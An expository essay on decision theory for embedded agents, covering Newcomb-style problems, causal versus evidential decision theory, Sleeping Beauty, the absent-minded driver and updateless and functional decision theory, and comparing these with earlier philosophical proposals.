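Eells's idea requires agents to know a lot about themselves. Lewis objected that some agents do not know their own desires, and Paul Horwich objected that an agent may know her desires without knowing how they produce her choice. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that an adequate model of deliberation can make Eells's idea work in Newcomb's problem. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that evidential and causal decision theory may still disagree if the predictor knows more than the agent about how the agent decides.

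An embedded agent will often be in that position. Suppose the predictor has already run a copy of a robot's program. The robot may know its goals, and even every line of its code, without knowing what the code will output until it has finished calculating. When it chooses, it learns the result of a calculation that the predictor has already done, which it could not have learned beforehand by introspection.

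Copies also give a version of the problem that needs no brain scanner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners separately decide whether to confess. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves eight. A prisoner who is 80 per cent confident that his partner will decide as he does can expect to serve 4 years if he confesses and 2.4 if he stays silent, so EDT recommends silence. CDT recommends confessing, because that shortens his sentence whatever his partner does. Ahmed finds most supposedly realistic Newcomb problems unconvincing but accepts this kind, and Schwarz, who supports CDT, agrees that neither answer is obviously wrong here.

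### An appointment with Death

Gibbard and Harper found a case that is harder for their own theory to handle. A man in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with him the next day. He can stay or go to Aleppo, and he will survive if Death goes to the other city. Death has already predicted where he will be and is very rarely wrong.

Suppose Death is right nine times in ten, and the man thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that he will go to Aleppo. The chance that Death will be in Aleppo is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. On CDT, the man has a 66 per cent chance of surviving in Damascus and a 34 per cent chance in Aleppo, so he should stay in Damascus. But as he becomes more confident that he will stay, he should also become more confident that Death will be in Damascus, which makes Aleppo look better. Whichever city he decides on, his decision is evidence that he should have chosen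 the other. EDT does not have this problem, because on EDT he has a 10 per cent chance of surviving in either city, so neither choice is better.

Jeffrey later introduced a test for such cases, calling a decision ratifiable if the chosen act still has the highest expected utility given the beliefs the agent would have after deciding. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who has decided to take one box will be confident that the million is there, and so will expect taking both to bring $1,001,000. Only the decision to take both boxes is ratifiable. Jeffrey hoped this test would let an evidential theory give the causal answer, but in 2004 he conceded that the two do not agree in every case. James Joyce argues that the reasons for wanting a ratifiable decision are themselves causal.

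In the Damascus case, neither city is ratifiable. But if the man can toss a coin that Death cannot predict, tossing it is ratifiable and gives him an even chance of escaping. This remedy is less reliable for a machine, because if its "coin" is a random-number generator in its own memory, a predictor who can read that memory can predict the toss.

Andy Egan's 2007 example concerns an assassin who knows that pulling the trigger is a sign of a brain lesion that spoils her aim. Suppose a hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and holding fire 0. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she has the lesion, shooting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, so on CDT she should shoot. But if deciding to shoot raises that chance to 80 per cent, shooting is worth −22. Egan concludes that CDT ignores relevant evidence. A ratifiability test uses this evidence and rejects shooting, but it also rejects holding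 fire, because an assassin who has decided not to shoot probably has no lesion and would hit her target.

### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Brian Skyrms, and later Frank Arntzenius and Joyce, treated this wavering as part of rational deliberation. The agent starts with a probability for each possible act. She uses these probabilities to estimate what the predictor expected, calculates the causal expected utility of each act, and shifts her probabilities towards the acts that look best. She repeats this until she has no reason to shift them again.

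Schwarz's textbook has an example with a red, a green and a transparent box, of which the agent can take one. The transparent box contains £100. The contents of the others depend on the prediction:

| | Red predicted | Green predicted | Transparent predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take red** | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| **Take green** | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| **Take transparent** | £100 | £100 | £100 |

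If all three predictions are equally likely, red is worth about £103 and the others £100, so the agent leans towards red. As she becomes confident that she will take red, she also becomes confident that the predictor expected this, and green now looks better. But if she became sure of taking green, green would be the worst choice. Let r be her probability of taking red and 1 − r her probability of taking green, and suppose the prediction has the same probabilities. Red and green are equally good when

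$$120r+90(1-r)=130r+70(1-r),$$

which gives r = 2/3. Both boxes are then worth £110, which beats the transparent box, and she has no reason to shift further. Taking the transparent box is also ratifiable, but only because all three boxes contain £100 if the predictor expected it. The slightest inclination towards red would make red look better.

The £110 figure holds if the predictor can foresee how strongly the agent leans towards each box but not which one she will take. If the predictor could also foresee her final choice, she would get £120 two thirds of the time and £70 otherwise, or about £103 on average.

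An agent can reach an equilibrium without having decided which box to pick up. Arntzenius and Joyce accept that rational deliberation may end in a set of probabilities instead of a decision, and that the agent may regret whatever she then does. Arntzenius, unlike Joyce, thinks this regret counts against the act's rationality. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation ought to settle on an act.

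Ahmed uses a problem with several equilibria to attack the dominance argument. In his Newcomb Insurance case, the transparent box is empty and the opaque one contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The agent trusts the predictor, so she will bet that the prediction was right. If she knows this and expects to take one box, she has good reason to do so, because she can expect $125. Yet taking both boxes and betting that the prediction was wrong would pay $50 more, whatever the prediction was. Ahmed argues that if CDT can lead an agent to a sequence of choices that she knows is worse than another, its supporters cannot appeal to dominance in the original problem.

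In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz replies that the agent controls only her present choice. When she picks her boxes, she cannot also make herself bet against the predictor later, so she should treat her future acts like those of another person. This defends the dominance argument for single choices. But the agent still has the problem of delegating to her future self, and under CDT she has no way to make her present and future selves cooperate.

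### Can a deliberating agent predict itself?

In these examples, an agent's deliberation is evidence about the world she is deliberating about. As she leans towards red, she learns what the red box probably contains. To use this evidence, she needs probabilities for her own acts, which some philosophers deny she can have.

Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction". While someone is deciding what to do, on his view, she has no degree of belief about what she will do. Wolfgang Spohn had argued in the 1970s that a decision theory should not assign probabilities to the agent's own options. If they are right, EDT cannot be stated in its usual form, because

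$$P(s\mid a)=\frac{P(s\text{ and }a)}{P(a)}$$

has the probability of the act in the denominator. Deliberation dynamics would also have nothing to start from.

One can usually measure a person's degree of belief by the odds she will accept, but an agent who has bet that she will take the red box has a new reason to take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a bet to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures. Bets are therefore an unreliable way to measure an agent's beliefs about her own acts, but this doesn't show that she has no such beliefs. Joyce thinks that an agent can have them while she deliberates. If she regards herself as free, he argues, she need not base them on her past behaviour, because her decision gives her new evidence about what she will do. CDT can do without probabilities for acts, but Joyce sees no reason to forbid them.

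For an embedded agent, Levi's restriction would bring back part of the dualistic picture. Alexei's button presses come from outside his game, so he can leave them out of his model of it. Emmy's actions are events in her world, and she may need to predict them to predict other things, such as whether her battery will last until evening. But Levi is right that self-prediction can go too far. If an agent becomes certain that it will take the five-dollar bill, its probability for taking the ten is zero, and EDT's formula for the value of taking the ten requires dividing by zero.

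### Choices that the past already settles

A deterministic world would settle every choice in advance, even if nobody were there to predict it. In 2013 Ahmed argued that CDT gives bad advice to agents who believe they live in such a world. Schwarz has described a similar puzzle. An agent is nearly certain that L is the true, deterministic system of laws and that the universe began in the exact state P. Somebody asks her to affirm or deny that L and P are both true, and she wants to speak truly. She should obviously affirm it. But L and P together entail which answer she gives:

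- Suppose they entail that she affirms it. If she had denied it, L or P would have been false, so her denial would have been true as well.
- Suppose they entail that she denies it, so that her answer is false. If she had affirmed it, L or P would have been false, so that answer would have been false as well.

In both cases the two answers do equally well, so CDT gives her no reason to affirm. If she has a slight doubt about L and P, CDT favors denying them.

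One response is to hold L and P fixed, since she cannot influence either. Affirming is then her best option. But to evaluate the answer she does not give, she must imagine that L and P are true and that she does something they rule out. That situation is contradictory, like the worlds Hintikka used to describe people who have not worked out what their beliefs imply. In 2023 Dmitri Gallow proposed an account on which neither the laws nor the beginning of the universe would have been different if she had chosen otherwise, but Schwarz is not convinced. Adam Elga, Boris Kment and others have suggested amendments to CDT, while Joyce, Melissa Fusco and Calum McNamara defend it against the objection. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Ahmed thinks CDT can be saved from the objection only by a modification that entails incompatibilism, the view that no choice is free if determinism is true.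 He regards this as a reason to reject CDT.

The outcome matters for a robot even if physics is not deterministic. If the robot's program is deterministic, the program and its input already settle its output.

### A predicted agent without a program

Unlike AIXI, the agents in these examples are embedded in one important respect, because the world can respond to them through more than their actions. They also have beliefs about their own choices, and Egan's assassin has a brain that may be damaged. But they are not smaller than their world in any way that affects their reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes CDT's common principles as standards for ideal agents, too demanding for humans. The agents are logically omniscient and find their equilibria without using time or memory. They also know themselves only through their beliefs, desires and inclinations, and have no description of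 the program that produces their choices.

Adding that description causes trouble for both theories. Suppose a logically omniscient robot knows its own program and input, and knows that the predictor ran an exact copy yesterday on the same input. It can work out that it will take, say, both boxes. EDT then cannot assign a value to taking one box, because that act has probability zero. CDT can, but to calculate the value the robot must suppose that it takes one box today while yesterday's run chose both, so that the same program gives two different outputs for the same input.

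## What should an agent believe when it does not know where or when it is?

If a predictor ran an exact copy of a robot yesterday, on the same input the robot receives today, the robot cannot tell which of the two runs it is. It could know every fact about the world, including when each run took place, and still not know whether its own run is the earlier or the later one. Philosophers call an agent's beliefs about who, where or when it is "self-locating beliefs". David Lewis represented them with centred worlds, each of which is a possible world together with a particular individual and time in it. AIXI does not need centred worlds, because it remembers its whole history and so always knows which step it is on.

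### One third or one half?

Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) introduced most philosophers to the standard example. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

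Elga's answer is one third. Beauty might be in any of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If someone told her that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so the two tails situations are equally likely. The researchers don't need the result until Monday night, so they could toss the coin then. If someone told her that it was Monday, she should give heads a probability of one half, because the coin would be fair and not yet tossed. So heads and Monday is as likely as tails and Monday, and all three situations have a probability of one third. Repeating the experiment a thousand times would also produce about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so about a third of wakings would follow heads.

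Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty's probability for heads should stay at one half. She knew on Sunday that she would wake up either way, so waking gives her no evidence about the coin. He assigned a probability of one quarter to each of the tails situations. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, Bayes's rule raises her probability for heads to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds, even if the coin has not been tossed yet. "Double halfers" avoid this by keeping her probability at one half after she learns that it is Monday, but they have to give up Bayes's rule for this kind of information.

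"Thirders", who agree with Elga, face their own difficulty. On Sunday, Beauty assigns heads a probability of one half. She is certain that she will assign it one third on Monday, even though she expects no new information about the coin and no lapse in her reasoning before then. This violates van Fraassen's principle that one should defer to one's future probabilities. Elga accepts the case as a new kind of counterexample to the principle. He thinks Beauty changes her mind because her place in time has become relevant to whether the coin lands heads.

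Most published positions are thirder, according to *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026). The paper adds an argument for one third that does not involve bets. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both mornings, however the coin lands. While she dreams, the day and the coin result are independent, so each of their four combinations has a probability of one quarter. Then the researchers wake her, which rules out the combination of heads and Tuesday. The other three remain equally likely, so the probability of heads is one third. A follower of Lewis can object that the original Beauty doesn't dream, but it would be strange if the answer depended on whether she does.

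### A driver who cannot count junctions

Economists had already found a case in which self-locating beliefs seem to wreck a good plan. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who has to drive home at midnight. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The junctions look alike, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one. He can randomise, so his plan is a single number p, his chance of continuing whenever he reaches a junction. Its expected payoff is

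$$4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2,$$

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Later he reaches a junction and reviews the plan. Someone who follows it reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so he gives 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose he keeps that belief fixed and considers a new p for this junction and any later one. The expected payoff is now

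$$\tfrac35\,(4p-3p^2)+\tfrac25\,\big(p+4(1-p)\big),$$

which is highest at p = 1/3. Switching seems to raise his prospects from 1.6 to 1.8, although nothing has happened that he did not expect. But a driver who reasons like this will do so at the first junction too, and his average payoff will fall to 1.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry answered in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no inconsistency. At one junction, the driver controls only what he does there. He should take it as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction, and compare his two actions here:

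$$\text{exit: }\tfrac35\cdot 0+\tfrac25\cdot 4=\tfrac85,$$

$$\text{continue: }\tfrac35\Big(\tfrac23\cdot 1+\tfrac13\cdot 4\Big)+\tfrac25\cdot 1=\tfrac85.$$

The two are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein had described this solution themselves and proved that it works for every optimal plan, but they did not think it was the only reasonable one. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to their critics, they ask why the driver should treat his present choice as "no evidence about future behavior" when he will face an identical situation later. Causal and evidential decision theory have the same disagreement about playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of oneself, and here the copy is the driver's later self.

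The reply also contains a puzzle about self-modification. The driver gets his plan from a computer program, which then offers to let him replace it with one that continues with a different probability at every junction. Piccione and Rubinstein find it intuitive that a rational driver would refuse. Yet if the replacement continues with probability 1/3, accepting seems to be worth 1.8 and refusing 1.6. Assuming that he controls only the present junction doesn't solve the puzzle, because the new program would also run at the next one. The intuition may be wrong. If he plans in the bar to accept a quarter of the time, his expected payoff rises from about 1.333 to 1.375. This is possible because a program installed at the first junction is still there at the second, which gives him a crude form of the memory he lacks in the original problem.

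### Which beliefs go with which decision theory?

Beauty's bets show how beliefs and decision theories interact. Suppose that each time she wakes, she chooses between Left, which pays x dollars if the coin landed heads, and Right, which pays $2 if it landed tails. On Sunday, the expected value of always choosing Left is x/2 dollars. The expected value of always choosing Right is $2, because she wakes twice if the coin lands tails and collects $2 each time. So she should plan to choose Left if x is above 4.

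Once she is awake, an agent who follows CDT counts only what today's choice causes. If she follows EDT, she also treats that choice as evidence that she chooses the same way at the other waking, so she counts the tails payoff twice.

| Beauty's probability for heads | Decision theory | Value of Left | Value of Right | Chooses Left if x is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | CDT | x/3 | 2/3 × 2 | 4 |
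| One third | EDT | x/3 | 2/3 × 4 | 8 |
| One half | CDT | x/2 | 1/2 × 2 | 2 |
| One half | EDT | x/2 | 1/2 × 4 | 4 |

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) uses the case x = 5, in which a thirder who follows EDT wrongly chooses Right. She counts the second tails waking twice, once in her beliefs and once in her decision theory.

In 2010 Briggs worked out which of these pairings expose Beauty to a sure loss. On Sunday, a halfer who follows CDT will accept a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads, if given a tiny bonus. At each waking she will accept one that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she loses $5 either way. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised these bets in 2004, and Briggs added a similar set for thirders who follow EDT.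 Briggs also proved that the other two pairings avoid a sure loss if Beauty is certain to bet the same way whenever her situation looks the same to her.

Vincent Conitzer showed in 2015 that pairing one half with EDT can still lead to a sure loss when Beauty's choice is evidence about what she does in a situation that looks different but mirrors her own. Suppose that after heads she wakes in a room that is red or blue at random, while after tails she wakes in a red room on one day and a blue room on the other. She sees red. Under the usual halfer rule, she discards every world in which she never wakes in a red room. This removes half of the heads worlds, so her probability for heads falls to one third. She also expects she would make the same choice on seeing blue, so EDT still counts tails twice. She now chooses Left only if x is above 8, although the colour has nothing to do with the coin.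 Briggs likewise counted the halfer rule's sensitivity to irrelevant details as a reason to prefer the thirder rule.

The driver fits the same scheme. When he wanted to switch to 1/3, he combined a thirder's beliefs with a choice that covered both junctions, as a thirder who follows EDT would. Aumann, Hart and Perry kept those beliefs but had him choose causally. Schwarz (2008) argues in *The Absentminded Driver* that halfers face no paradox. For a halfer, reaching a junction gives no evidence about how the trip will end, so a plan is worth 4p − 3p² both in the bar and on the road. Piccione and Rubinstein thought the conflict survived under a halfer's beliefs, but they held the driver's belief about his location fixed while varying his plan.

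In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer generalised the two successful pairings to decision problems in which an agent forgets things. If a plan was best in advance, an agent using either pairing never has a reason to depart from it later. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) adds that the agent would keep to exactly the same plans under both pairings if it never faces the same situation twice in one history.

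*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) applies this kind of reasoning to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor makes the forecast by simulating the agent, and the agent assigns probability one half to being the simulation. Taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the opaque box if the agent is the simulation, and costs the agent $1,000 otherwise. CDT then recommends taking one box, as long as the agent cares about what the real agent receives.

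### Finding a good plan

A plan can pass one of these tests and still be bad. Suppose the two occasions now look identical to the agent that earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for one of each. If it presses green with probability p, it earns 10p² + 5(1 − p)² on average. Always pressing red passes the causal test, because a single green press would cost the agent the $5. Pressing green with probability 1/3 also passes, because green and red are then equally good on each occasion, even though this plan earns only $3.33 on average, the least of any. Only always pressing green passes the evidential test, because under that test both presses change together.

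For any such problem, the value of a plan is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities of choosing each action, and the causal test checks only whether a small change to those probabilities would raise that value. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* uses this connection to prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Finding a plan that passes the evidential test is also NP-hard. Finding one that passes the causal test belongs to an easier class of problems, but is probably still hard. A small agent may therefore have to settle for a plan that it cannot improve by changing one action at a time.

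The causal approach has another advantage when several forgetful agents interact. Such games may have no Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends Piccione and Rubinstein's solution to these games and proves that every finite one has an equilibrium of the modified kind. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) also proves that an equilibrium based on CDT always exists.

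### How two fields found the same problem

Economists came to the problem through the theory of games with imperfect recall, which Harold Kuhn and J. R. Isbell developed in the 1950s. One of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples is the Sleeping Beauty problem without the name. They describe two sets of beliefs, one that gives each situation a probability of one third and one that gives one half to the heads waking and one quarter to each tails waking, and they notice that the second can be exploited. At every waking, a halfer would accept a bet that wins $1.10 after heads and loses $1 after tails. Because she wakes twice after tails, she would be risking $2 to win $1.10 on a fair coin. Piccione and Rubinstein still decline to say which beliefs are right.

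Philosophers came to the problem separately. Elga reports that Robert Stalnaker gave it its name after learning of such examples from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. But Elga knew the economists' work, and in his first footnote he credits Piccione and Rubinstein as well as *The Forgetful Passenger*, a second paper by Aumann, Hart and Perry. That paper's method of analysing lottery tickets also gives one third.

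After that, philosophers mostly argued among themselves about Beauty, and only a few, including Schwarz and Wlodek Rabinowicz, returned to the driver. Rabinowicz concludes in *Remarks on the absentminded driver* that the danger of inconsistency is only apparent. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, took part in both debates. Piccione and Rubinstein answered him and other critics in 1997, and Briggs later discussed his argument about Beauty's bets. Lipman, another of the 1997 critics, objected to the idea that there is one true way to model a forgetful agent.

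Later work in computer science draws on both fields. *Imperfect-Recall Games* cites Piccione and Rubinstein, Briggs, and Oesterheld and Conitzer together on how to avoid sure losses. Writers on agent foundations also used the economists' work directly. For example, Wei Dai's LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver* discusses Aumann, Hart and Perry's paper.

### Are these beliefs at all?

In the original experiment, a thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT make the same bets, so we cannot tell from Beauty's bets which of the two she is. Some people conclude that there is nothing further to find out. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, suggested that an agent choose by the combined effects of its decision everywhere it makes that decision. The agent can do this while keeping the probability of heads at one half and without asking what day it is. On this view,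 disagreements about self-locating probability are really about what the agent wants.

Stuart Armstrong has developed the idea in detail. Suppose a laboratory starts one robot if a coin lands heads and two identical robots if it lands tails. It offers each robot a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If the robots care about the total money they make together, each should pay up to 67 cents, as a thirder following CDT would. If they care about the average per robot, each should pay up to 50 cents. In both cases, the robots give tails a probability of one half and need no opinion about which robot they are.

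But choices underdetermine ordinary beliefs in the same way. If someone doubles the weight she gives to rain and halves how much she cares about what happens when it rains, she will make the same decisions, yet nobody infers that weather forecasts express preferences. The date is also a matter of fact, and if Beauty guesses that it is Tuesday, she can check her guess against a calendar.

A defender of the preference view can accept that there is a fact about the date and still deny that there is a uniquely correct probability for it. Briggs helps this case by showing that even if Beauty wants only to be accurate, the probability she should give heads depends on how she counts her wakings. If her Brier score measures her error at each waking, she should give heads one third to minimise her expected total error over all the wakings, or one half to minimise her expected average error per waking.

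This seems to me too quick as a reason to abandon the beliefs altogether.

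## Did philosophers already have the updateless and functional theories?

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) on LessWrong in 2009. His suggestion that an agent count the effects of its decision everywhere it makes that decision comes from this theory. Under UDT, an agent should act on the policy that looked best before it observed anything. By 2009, philosophers had spent more than twenty years on theories in which an act is judged by the plan or disposition behind it.

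Counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in the same year, is a good test of these theories. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent first hears of this after the coin has landed tails, when the predictor asks for the $100.

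Paying now brings the agent nothing, so it refuses under both CDT and EDT. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

### Judging acts by plans

David Gauthier wanted to show that it is rational to keep an agreement even when breaking it would benefit us more. According to Parfit (2001), Gauthier held that we should aim to benefit ourselves through our dispositions rather than our acts. On this view, a disposition is rational if we can expect to do best by having it, and acts that follow from a rational disposition are rational too. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) restates Gauthier's 1986 proposal in terms of plans. If the plan with the highest expected utility at time t₀ involves doing A at a later time t₁, the agent should do A at t₁.

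The rule doesn't specify t₀. If t₀ is before the toss, the agent should pay the mugger, and if it is after, the agent should refuse.

In 1993 Gauthier retreated to a narrower rule, that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. This rule handles Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Once in town he should pay, because without the plan he would be dead. In counterfactual mugging, an agent under the rule should refuse to pay once the coin has landed tails, because paying would leave it $100 worse off than if it had never adopted the plan.

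Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice (1990) relies on resolutions the agent has actually made. The agent ranks plans as it would if it could settle everything in a single choice, resolves on the best one and then keeps to it. Greene compares the resolution to an anchor dropped when the agent sees which plan is best. Someone who first hears of the mugging after the toss has made no resolution, so resolute choice gives the same advice as CDT. Bermúdez (2010) objects more generally that resolute choice seems compelling to someone assessing the whole sequence of choices, but the agent who needs guidance is in the middle of it.

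Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, removes the need for the agent to have actually made a resolution. He starts with a case from Elga, Frank Arntzenius and John Hawthorne that has no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. The pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to her, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. Whatever she does with the other pieces, she gains by accepting the one in front of her. So she takes them all and gets 1 − 10 = −9.

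Elga and his co-authors blame Eve's inability to bind herself to stopping. Meacham replies that an Eve who could bind herself would be facing a different problem, and that a decision rule can help the Eve who can't. The rule tells her to do what she would have bound herself to do. Let a comprehensive strategy CS assign an act to every decision problem an agent could face. Its cohesive expected utility is

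$$CoEU(CS)=\sum_i ic(w_i:CS)\,iu(w_i),$$

where the wᵢ are possible worlds, and ic and iu are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. The agent finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act it assigns to the present problem. What the agent has learned helps determine which problem it is in, but has no effect on how it ranks the strategies. This is what Dai means by "updateless", and the journal received Meacham's article in 2008, a year before Dai's post.

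The colon in the formula is a placeholder. An evidential version uses the probability of each world given that the agent follows the strategy, and a causal version uses the probability that the strategy would bring that world about. Greene finds a difficulty in the causal version. The initial probabilities are meant to precede all evidence, and an agent with no evidence doesn't know the date. In Newcomb's problem, the causal version favors a one-boxing strategy only if the probability that the prediction is still to come is more than about 0.001, and it is hard to see where that probability would come from. Meacham notes that under his rule, an alcoholic should go to a bar even if she expects to give in, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

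Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* repairs Gauthier's rule by evaluating dispositions at a fixed time, the "critical point", which is the last natural opportunity to shape them before the choice. In Newcomb's problem that point comes before the prediction, so the agent should take one box. The computer scientist Gary Drescher objected that if the predictor examined the universe before the agent was born, the critical point comes too late to affect the prediction, and the agent will take both boxes.

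### A decision that causes the prediction

Spohn had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. His argument depends on separating the decision from the act and uses no special rule about plans.

Spohn explains it with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay someone $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows that he intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make him ill for a few hours. He doesn't have to drink it to be paid, so he will have no reason to drink it at noon. If he knows this, it is hard to see how he can form the intention. Spohn answers that a real decision, made before midnight, causes both the scan result and the drinking. Someone choosing whether to make that decision should compare getting $10,000 and a few hours of illness with getting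 neither. He should decide to drink, and at noon he carries out the decision.

Eells had also looked for a common cause of the act and the prediction, but he took it to be a cause of the agent's beliefs and desires. In Spohn's model the common cause is the decision. The agent first draws a causal graph that includes its own decision. It then removes the decision and draws an arrow from the act to everything else the decision caused, including the prediction. The arrow may point backwards in time, but it only records that the two have a common cause. The agent then maximises expected utility in the usual way. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, Spohn still advises smoking. He would advise against it if the desire itself caused cancer.

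In the standard story, though, the agent first hears of the boxes after the prediction. Spohn suggests that a rational agent may have been committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. He accepts that this may be the weak part of his account, and says that nobody yet knows the right general rule for an agent with several decisions to make. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, derives one-boxing by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal model. Its abstract describes this approach as closer to Nozick's story.

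### Choosing the output of a program

Dai's agent is a program, S. It receives an input X and has to return an output. It represents the world as a list of other programs, some of which may run S as a part. For each possible output Y, it estimates how all these programs would run if S returned Y on input X, and it returns

$$Y^*=\operatorname*{argmax}_Y\sum_E P_Y(E)\,U(E),$$

where E is a complete history of the programs and U(E) is its utility. S never uses X to rule out any of the programs. In a later version, it chooses its outputs for all possible inputs at once.

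In counterfactual mugging, the world runs S on the input "tails" whichever way the coin lands. After tails, the run produces the agent's answer, and after heads, it produces the prediction. Returning "pay" is worth $4,950 on average and returning "refuse" is worth nothing, so S pays. Dai left the estimates P_Y to a component he called the program's mathematical intuition, and didn't say how it would work.

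Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a closely related rule (FDT). They regard an agent's decision process as a mathematical function that takes beliefs and observations and returns an act. With P for the agent's beliefs and x for its observations, the rule is

$$FDT(P,x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_a\;\mathbb E\big[V\mid do\big(FDT(P,x)=a\big)\big].$$

The *do* means that the agent imagines setting the function's output to a, and V is the value of what would follow. In CDT, the agent imagines setting the physical act instead.

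Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other almost certainly will too, although neither affects the other. They say that two systems computing the same function "subjunctively depend" on it. When an agent imagines its function returning "one box", it imagines the predictor's model of it returning "one box" as well. A gene that causes cancer doesn't compute the agent's decision, so the agent holds its chance of cancer fixed and smokes.

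FDT gives an answer for the robot that knows its own program and knows that the predictor ran a copy of it yesterday, because the robot imagines both runs changing together.

The table applies the theories to three problems. It sets aside Eells's tickle defence and assumes that Gauthier's and Fisher's rules apply to the plan or disposition as evaluated before the toss, where possible.

| Theory | Counterfactual mugging, first heard of after tails | Newcomb's problem, predicted before the agent's birth | Gene that causes smoking and cancer |
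|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Refuse | Both boxes | Smoke |
| EDT | Refuse | One box | Abstain |
| Gauthier's 1986 rule | Pay | Both boxes | Smoke |
| Resolute choice | Refuse | Both boxes | Smoke |
| Cohesive theory, causal | Pay if the agent could have bound itself before the prediction | Both boxes | Smoke |
| Cohesive theory, evidential | Pay | One box | Abstain |
| Disposition-based theory | Pay | Both boxes | Smoke |
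| Reflexive causal graphs | Pay if already committed before the prediction | Both boxes | Smoke |
| UDT and FDT | Pay | One box | Smoke |

UDT and FDT are the only theories that recommend paying the mugger, taking one box even when the prediction is older than the agent, and smoking. They do so because they treat the agent as an algorithm that can run in several places and has the same output in all of them. The causal theories require a decision, plan or disposition early enough to influence the predictor. The evidential theories require only a correlation, so they treat a predictor and a gene the same way.

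Meacham came close to this as well. In a footnote, he describes a "global" version of his theory, which picks the best assignment of strategies to all possible agents and requires each agent to follow the strategy assigned to it. Such a theory can coordinate two copies that never meet, but it doesn't include the claim that they must choose alike because they run the same program.

### Who overlooked whom?

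In 2024 Dai wrote on LessWrong that he found it curious that academics had neither taken up nor reinvented any of his ideas, and he asked how large academia's blind spots were. Sylvester Kollin, who also writes about decision theory on LessWrong, replied that the main reasons were the lack of a rigorous proposal and of a published paper. He added that philosophers had produced similar ideas earlier, and named resolute choice and cohesive decision theory. Another reader asked how large LessWrong's own blind spots were, since philosophers' standard online encyclopedia covers resolute choice.

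Kollin also quoted Hilary Greaves, who said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that nobody had written up updateless and functional decision theory as precisely as the causal and evidential theories. She could not tell whether they were real competitors to those theories or intriguing ideas that might one day lead to a competitor.

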